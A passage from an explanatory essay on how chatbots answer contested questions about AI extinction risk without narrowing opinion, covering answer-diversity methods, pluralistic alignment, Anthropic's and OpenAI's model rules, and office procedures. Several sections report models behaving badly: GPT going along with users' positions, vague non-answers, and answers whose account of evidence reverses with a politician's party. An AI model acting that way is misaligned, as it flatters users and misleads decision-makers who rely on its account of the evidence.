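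In one of the published examples, the original model was asked six times for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, and it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The six roles gave that novel, *The Great Gatsby*, *The Midnight Library*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Night Fire*. The second set of answers is more varied, but *The Night Fire*, a Michael Connelly thriller, is a doubtful answer to the question.

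MoDA measures the distance between answers by comparing vectors, which can miss a reversed position. This could be a serious weakness on AI policy, because training would then give little reward for reaching the opposite conclusion and more for changing the subject. DARLING's classifier is better suited to such questions, if it recognizes the disagreement.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some layers of a tuned model to their state before tuning. This widened the range of correct answers and worked well with verbalized sampling. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to vary their answers on demand, and reports gains in maths and programming.

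### Training a model to list its alternatives

The training method closest to what a forecaster needs is in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to give several answers in one reply, with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence therefore lowers the reward far more than one given with 10%.

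The test used medical cases in which several diagnoses fit the symptoms. The list of three diagnoses contained more correct ones on average (0.77 against 0.65) than three separate replies from a model trained to give one answer and a confidence level, and it used less than half the text. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so people who read only the first diagnosis would be worse off with the list.

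Unlike random sampling, this approach separates variety from uncertainty. A model trained this way could list plausible causes of an AI catastrophe with a confidence level for each. Such answers are hard to reward because nobody can mark them as correct. Developers could train on short-term questions about AI whose answers are already known and hope that the skill carries over to questions that can't be marked.

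### Searching for scenarios without ranking them

Scenario planners prepare for several futures without trying to say which is most likely. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) automates this with a search program instead of a language model.

An analyst describes the actors, the starting situation, and the events that can happen, with the conditions and effects of each. In a simplified version of a 1972 exercise at the oil company Shell, war can break out, the United States can resupply its ally, and an oil cartel can respond with an embargo, but only while its members are united. The program then searches for sequences of events up to a set length, such as five events, and discards those that break a rule. It keeps one scenario for each distinct outcome it can reach. It doesn't consider how likely a scenario is, so it doesn't favor familiar futures over strange ones.

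Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on relations among six countries, starting from records up to 1 January 2021. Its scenarios put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war by January 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2% of the time. This comparison overstates the program's foresight, because the researchers published their rules after the wars had happened. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

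For AI catastrophe, this kind of search could correct models' tendency to name loss of control nearly every time. If the analyst's rules allow a terrorist group to get hold of a capable model, the search produces misuse scenarios, however rarely people write about them. But it can't produce an event the analyst never thought of, so the range of scenarios could end up limited by the analyst instead of the model. The scenarios also have no probabilities attached, so the share that end in catastrophe is not an estimate of the risk.

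### What researchers have tried on forecasts

Few of these methods have been tested on contested forecasts. Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on tasks such as creative writing, simulating conversations, listing facts and generating maths problems. DARLING's tests cover writing, following general instructions and maths, and MoDA's closest task to forecasting is proposing scientific hypotheses. Good results on these tasks show that a model can produce more jokes or hypotheses, but they don't show that it can give a fair range of views on whether AI will escape human control.

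*Prompting for Policy* (2025), the most direct test of prompting on real forecasts, gave a model more than 2,000 invented personas and had it answer 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The personas made no significant difference to accuracy, and the forecasts stayed very close together, unlike those of the human panel. Describing a different person in the prompt doesn't give the model that person's information. Combining different models has a better record, as Aitchison and colleagues found with their panels on Metaculus questions, though those questions had answers against which forecasts could be checked.

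Kauk's question about existential risk would be an easy way to test the other methods. Researchers could ask the same models the question using a plain prompt, a reworded one, verbalized sampling and a request for every plausible cause. People who don't know which prompt produced each answer could then discard the bad causes and arguments and count the distinct ones that remain. A method that spreads out the estimates without producing more sound arguments has only added noise.

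## How a model could answer contested questions about AI without narrowing opinion

Suppose a legislator's adviser asks a chatbot how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The legislator votes on an AI bill next week, and staff in dozens of other offices are asking much the same question. A good answer helps the adviser without leading every office to the same conclusion. The table gives invented examples of four kinds of reply, though the survey figures in the third are real.

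| Kind of reply | What the adviser might read |
|---|---|
| A single number | The risk is about 10%. |
| Positions with reasons | Some researchers think the risk is negligible, because companies would notice dangerous behaviour and fix it. Others think it is high, because nobody knows how to control systems more capable than people. |
| A number with its sources and spread | In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, and one in twenty said 70% or more. In 2022, superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. |
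| The adviser's estimate first | What figure would you give, and what is your main reason? After that, here is the range of expert views. |

### Comparing the four replies

The single number is the quickest answer to use, but it is probably an estimate of the wrong thing. The 10% that models typically gave Kauk covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so an estimate for extinction alone should be no higher. The single number also narrows opinion the most, because every office that trusts it moves towards the same estimate. It may still improve the estimate of an adviser whose only other source is one alarming article, though nobody can check that against an outcome.

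A list of positions and the reasons for them is more useful in a hearing. If a witness testifies that companies would catch dangerous behaviour in time, the adviser already knows what critics would reply. But the list doesn't show how many informed people hold each position, so the adviser may conclude that the field is evenly split. Velez and colleagues' test on social media suggests that balanced accounts push people less than slanted ones, but it measured average attitudes, not how varied they were.

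Giving the number with its sources shows how much informed people disagree, and the adviser can put it in a memo that others can check. The answer still depends on which figures the model reports. The mean answer in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, more than three times the median, so a model that always quoted the median would lead readers to lower estimates than one that quoted the mean. Someone who sees only 0.38%, 5% and 70% also has no way to choose between them. Adding the main reasons for the low and high estimates would give readers a basis for choosing, though it would make the reply longer. This combination is probably the best default for most advisers.

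Asking the adviser to make an estimate before seeing the model's figures should weaken anchoring, because the adviser then has their own view to compare with those figures. Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment supports working alone first only when there is time. An adviser about to enter a hearing would reasonably resent being asked, so a model should suggest this without insisting. A sycophantic model may also shift its answer towards the adviser's estimate if the adviser shares it. The adviser can avoid that by writing the estimate down and keeping it private.

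No one seems to have compared these four replies in an experiment on AI risk. Researchers could ask people to estimate the risk of extinction, randomly give each person one kind of reply, and then ask again. If the estimates followed a bell curve, about 160 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a standard deviation 20% lower in one group than in another. Real estimates are lopsided, so the experiment would need more people. Researchers should also ask participants to list arguments on both sides, because a group's estimates can stay just as varied even when its members list half as many different arguments.

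### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) ask what alignment should mean when people disagree, and describe three forms of pluralism that a model could aim for.

In Overton pluralism, a single reply presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The adviser and every other office would read arguments that the risk is negligible, that it is moderate and that it is high.

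In steerable pluralism, the model adopts a viewpoint on request. The adviser could ask for the best case that the extinction risk is negligible and then for the best case that it is high. That may be better preparation for a debate than a summary that softens both. But an adviser who asks only for the legislator's existing view gets a better-argued version of it and no warning about its weak points. Steering therefore preserves the offices' mistakes along with their differences of opinion.

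In distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as some population does. If the population is the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey, one reply in twenty would put the risk at 70% or more. If 20 offices each asked once, the chance that at least one would get such a reply is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The offices would end up as divided as the researchers, but only by chance. The result also depends heavily on the population, since superforecasters gave far lower estimates than researchers, although to a narrower question. This form is better suited to predicting what a group thinks, such as how the adviser's constituents would answer a poll on AI risk.

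Sorensen and colleagues also present early evidence that standard tuning makes a model match the distribution of people's answers less well, which fits the later finding that tuning makes a model's answers less varied. The mismatch matters less for this adviser, who needs to see the range of answers in one reply, so Overton pluralism is the natural default here, with steering as a follow-up.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

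Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to help people reason and weigh evidence well, and to avoid encouraging "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views".

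On political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information, avoid volunteering opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. It should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But it should also disagree with experts when it has good reason, match its confidence to the evidence even when official bodies take a different view, and never give vague answers just to avoid controversy.

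Extinction risk falls under both sets of instructions. It is a factual question about the future, so an honest answer might include Claude's own estimate, but it is also central to a political dispute in which any estimate helps one side. The constitution mostly leaves such conflicts to Claude's judgement. The most natural reading is that Claude should give the range first and add its own estimate if the adviser asks.

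### OpenAI's rules for GPT

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganized around five values on 29 October 2026. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), a model under the new Spec can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also shouldn't shape its answers to please people.

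Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against models privately deciding what a user "really" wants. A model can raise facts and consequences the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made. Mowshowitz judges the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

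The previous version is therefore still a useful guide to the details. That version (OpenAI, 2025) barred models from steering users towards an agenda, including by emphasizing some viewpoints and omitting others. On topics with several perspectives, the model had to give the strongest arguments for each, with attention proportional to how widely accepted and well supported by evidence each position was. Refusing to discuss a divisive topic also counted as an agenda, because it implicitly endorses the status quo.

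Users could ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model wasn't supposed to adopt one unasked. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction overrides the default of objectivity. An adviser who mentions working for a sceptical legislator should therefore get the same range of views as anyone else. The October update added guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what users want. That could make the rule harder to follow, because a memory that helps a model choose the right level of detail can also reveal which answer the user would like.

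### What the developers have at stake

Both companies have an interest in how legislators see AI. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's commercial success gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. They also say AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused companies should be at the front of its development. So a document that shapes Claude's training takes a position on something close to the adviser's question and on what should follow from it. Such documents probably aren't the main reason models usually estimate 10%, since Kauk found similar figures across many developers. They could have more effect on models' advice about who should build AI.

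OpenAI calls broad access to AI the best path forward and lists maintaining its "license to operate" among the goals behind the Spec. Strict limits on AI development could conflict with both. The company also pledges never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the standing instructions it adds to a conversation. This promise is useful, but it doesn't cover accidental slant from training.

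### How the models behave

Neither company claims that its models always follow the rules. OpenAI says its models may break them because training can lag behind a change in the Spec, teach the wrong behaviour by accident, or miss situations that come up only in real use.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the largest relevant test of how people see models' answers, which covered politics in general. More than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI's models, at four times that of Google's. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

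These results suggest that many readers saw OpenAI's models as slanted, but perceived slant is an imperfect measure of actual bias. An accurate answer can look biased to someone who has the facts wrong, and a reply that leaves out an option can still sound neutral. The models also date from May 2025 or earlier.

In the more recent results of *Advising or Convincing?*, Anthropic's Sonnet usually reached no verdict on policy questions, which fits the instruction not to volunteer political opinions. But if users were asking for a verdict, some of those replies may be the vague answers that the constitution forbids. GPT tended to go along with the user's position, which seems to conflict with the rule against telling people what they want to hear, though the models may not yet have been trained on the new Spec.

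OpenAI has also tested its models for political bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that the company never defined bias. The test checked whether ChatGPT acted as if it had political opinions, amplified users' emotional language or covered contested topics one-sidedly. Only the last directly concerns the range of views a reader sees.

Researchers could measure coverage more directly by asking a model the adviser's question hundreds of times and counting how often its replies include estimates below 1% and above 50%. Suppose the model included the low estimates in 80% of replies and the high ones in 70%, independently of each other. Only 56% of replies would include both, so 44 offices in 100 would get a reply that left out the low estimates, the high ones, or both. The researchers could repeat the test with a user who sounds sceptical and one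 who sounds alarmed, to see whether the range of estimates changes.

### False balance and evasion

Giving positions equal space can mislead when support for them is uneven. If a model gives half its reply to researchers who put the risk at 70% or more, it exaggerates the support for a view that one researcher in twenty holds. OpenAI's rule of proportionate attention avoids this, but it would give that view only 15 words of a 300-word reply, too few to explain why anyone expects a catastrophe. If every office got such a reply, people would still learn what the minority concludes but might not learn why.

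A model can avoid both problems by stating the percentage of researchers who hold a view, then explaining the argument for it in as much detail as the argument needs, regardless of how many hold it. The adviser would learn that few researchers put the risk above 70%, and also the best reason those few have.

Balance can also become an excuse for not answering questions about AI risk that have plain answers. For example, an adviser might misread the 2023 survey as showing that 5% of researchers expect extinction. A model should correct this by explaining that 5% is the median probability that researchers gave. OpenAI ruled out "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists, and Askell and Carlsmith call deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice".

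The right approach is less clear when the evidence favours one side without settling the matter. If new experiments showed that a method for controlling advanced AI worked much better than most researchers had expected, the estimates from 2023 would be out of date, and a model that kept repeating them would mislead people. The model should say when the survey it cites was done and which way the newer evidence points, even though this would narrow opinion somewhat.

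The legislator also has to vote, so the adviser may ask for the model's own estimate, and a refusal wouldn't help much. The model could give a figure with a wide range, and add that other models give similar figures and probably learned from the same sources. An adviser who knows this is less likely to ask three chatbots and treat their agreement as confirmation.

### Different answers for different users

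If two offices on the same committee get different chatbot answers to the same question, their staff may argue about the facts only because the answers differed. Different answers also make it harder to check what advice the legislature received. In AlgorithmWatch's test, a model's account of the evidence reversed depending on a politician's party, which shows how answers could differ without any user asking for it.

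This is a serious objection to distributional pluralism and to steering that nobody requested. It hardly affects Overton pluralism, because every office can get the same range of views. A model could still rotate the order, so that with four positions, each came first for a quarter of users and everyone read the same content. This would help if readers give extra weight to the first position, since a fixed order would then favour that position in every office. The benefit would be small if readers mostly ignore the order, which is easy to test.

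### Who decides which views are reasonable

Any balanced reply has to include some views and leave out others. Including "stop developing more capable AI" in a list of options presents it as a serious policy. Omitting it favours the business of the model's maker, perhaps without anyone intending that, and readers seldom notice a missing option, though they can discount an opinion they disagree with.

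OpenAI writes that if it trained models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". No developer can avoid a narrower form of this power, because it has to choose which views deserve a place in a reply. Neutrality doesn't solve the problem, since, as Harrison notes, a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo. In AI policy, continuing at the present pace is a choice, but a model could easily treat it as the default and present only the other proposals as needing a defense.

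Developers could give up part of this power by taking the range of views from outside sources. A model could draw on published surveys and name the group that answered each one. An outside panel of people who disagree about AI risk could also publish a list of positions, with the best argument for each, and developers could test whether their models cover them. This moves the power to whoever designs the survey or picks the panel. People who choose to work on AI, for example, may see its risks differently from everyone else. But an adviser can read a published list and complain about what is missing, which is much harder when the range is set only in a model's training.

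Companies that build products on a model can also change its defaults. In an example from its 2025 Spec, OpenAI let a developer instruct the model to oppose affirmative action, and acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. Similarly, an adviser who used a lobby group's chatbot could get one side of the extinction debate with no sign that the other was missing. The Spec did not allow outside customization to introduce such omissions where users expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT itself, so the adviser has reason to ask who configured the tool.

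### The case for different constitutions

If every developer drew the boundary in the same place, every model would leave out the same views. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, argued in a March 2026 talk that publishing such documents helps people choose which AI to use, especially when companies take many different approaches. He was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic.

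Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who worked on the study of perceived slant, sees a similar advantage in models with different political views. He told Harrison that this "lowers the stakes", because no single company would seem to dictate values to everyone. He also asked whether it is good for people to choose an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

The published documents differ in philosophy. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the contrast may have widened in October. But a model following either document would likely give the adviser much the same reply, a balanced account with an opinion on request. Two developers can disagree about what makes an AI system good and still produce models that write nearly identical briefings, particularly if the models learned from much the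 same text.

Differences in method would help more. One company's model could start with the spread of expert estimates, while another's could openly argue for its own estimate and answer challenges. An adviser who consulted both would get complementary replies. But many people use only one chatbot, and some will pick the one that confirms their views. Opinion across society would then stay varied, but each person would encounter less disagreement. That trade-off seems worth accepting only if every model still gives the full range of estimates when asked.

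### What users can do

Companies may do little of this on their own. Tech Policy Press' *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable* argues that they lack business incentives to make chatbots less agreeable, so users will have to demand more varied information. That may be too pessimistic, since people in the study Harrison describes trusted neutral answers more and were more willing to use the models that gave them. However, Maier and colleagues found that people trusted chatbots they considered sycophantic.

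The adviser can take some precautions alone, such as writing down an estimate, the main reason for it and what would change their mind before opening the chatbot. Helming and Marsh's guidelines for political offices give the example of Alex, an official who has to write a brief on traffic congestion. Using only the department's files, Alex first lists the people affected, their interests and the trade-offs between them. Alex sends the list to a manager before using a chatbot and labels anything added later, so the manager can see which ideas Alex added after starting to use the chatbot.

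Helming and Marsh also recommend swap tests. The adviser could ask about extinction risk twice, once for a legislator who thinks the fears are overblown and once for one who is alarmed. If the estimate or the recommendation changes, the model is fitting its answer to the audience. The adviser could also have the model assess the same argument for strict regulation twice, attributing it first to a campaign group and then to an AI company. Different assessments would suggest that the model is judging the source more than the argument.

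### What institutions can do

For work that could influence a decision, Helming and Marsh want one person to be responsible for how the office used the chatbot and another to check that use. The first person keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the office accepted or doubted, and which other ways of framing the issue it considered. The team periodically reviews a sample of these records for framings that recur and groups of people who are repeatedly left out. Uses that can't affect the decision, such as copying data into a table, don't need these steps.

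Recording first estimates also lets an office combine them more accurately. In the earlier example, errors are independent, people typically miss a figure by 20 points, the model typically misses by 10, and each person gives the model 80% of the weight. With five staff members, the average of their revised estimates typically misses by about 8.2 points. If the office averages their first estimates and then gives the model 44% of the weight, the result typically misses by about 6.7. The office needs the first estimates to get this gain, which is smaller when errors are shared.

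The procedure takes time, and busy managers may approve records without reading them. It is also more reliable at revealing a chatbot's influence than at preventing it. Even in Helming and Marsh's invented example, where everyone follows the steps, the manager suspects the chatbot influenced the first shortlist too much.

Some work should therefore be done without models. A legislature's research service could give the extinction question to two analysts, only one of whom may use a chatbot, and publish both briefings. The unaided analyst might find an argument that the models leave out. If the service did this for a few dozen questions a year, it could also compare how varied the two sets of briefings are. De Rooij and Biskjaer report preliminary evidence that people's ideas stay more alike on later tasks after using a chatbot, which suggests choosing an unaided analyst who rarely discusses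 the subject with one. Duplicating every briefing would be wasteful, so the practice makes most sense for questions like this one, where an error could go unnoticed for years.

Funders can apply the same idea to research. They could ask the leading models many times which approaches to reducing AI risk deserve money, then have experts look for sound approaches that the models rarely mention. The experts' judgement matters more than rarity, because many rarely mentioned ideas are bad. Following Kitcher's argument, a funder could reserve part of its budget for the approaches the experts consider sound. It would have to repeat this every year or two, because once it publishes its list, new models will learn from the list and start recommending those approaches.
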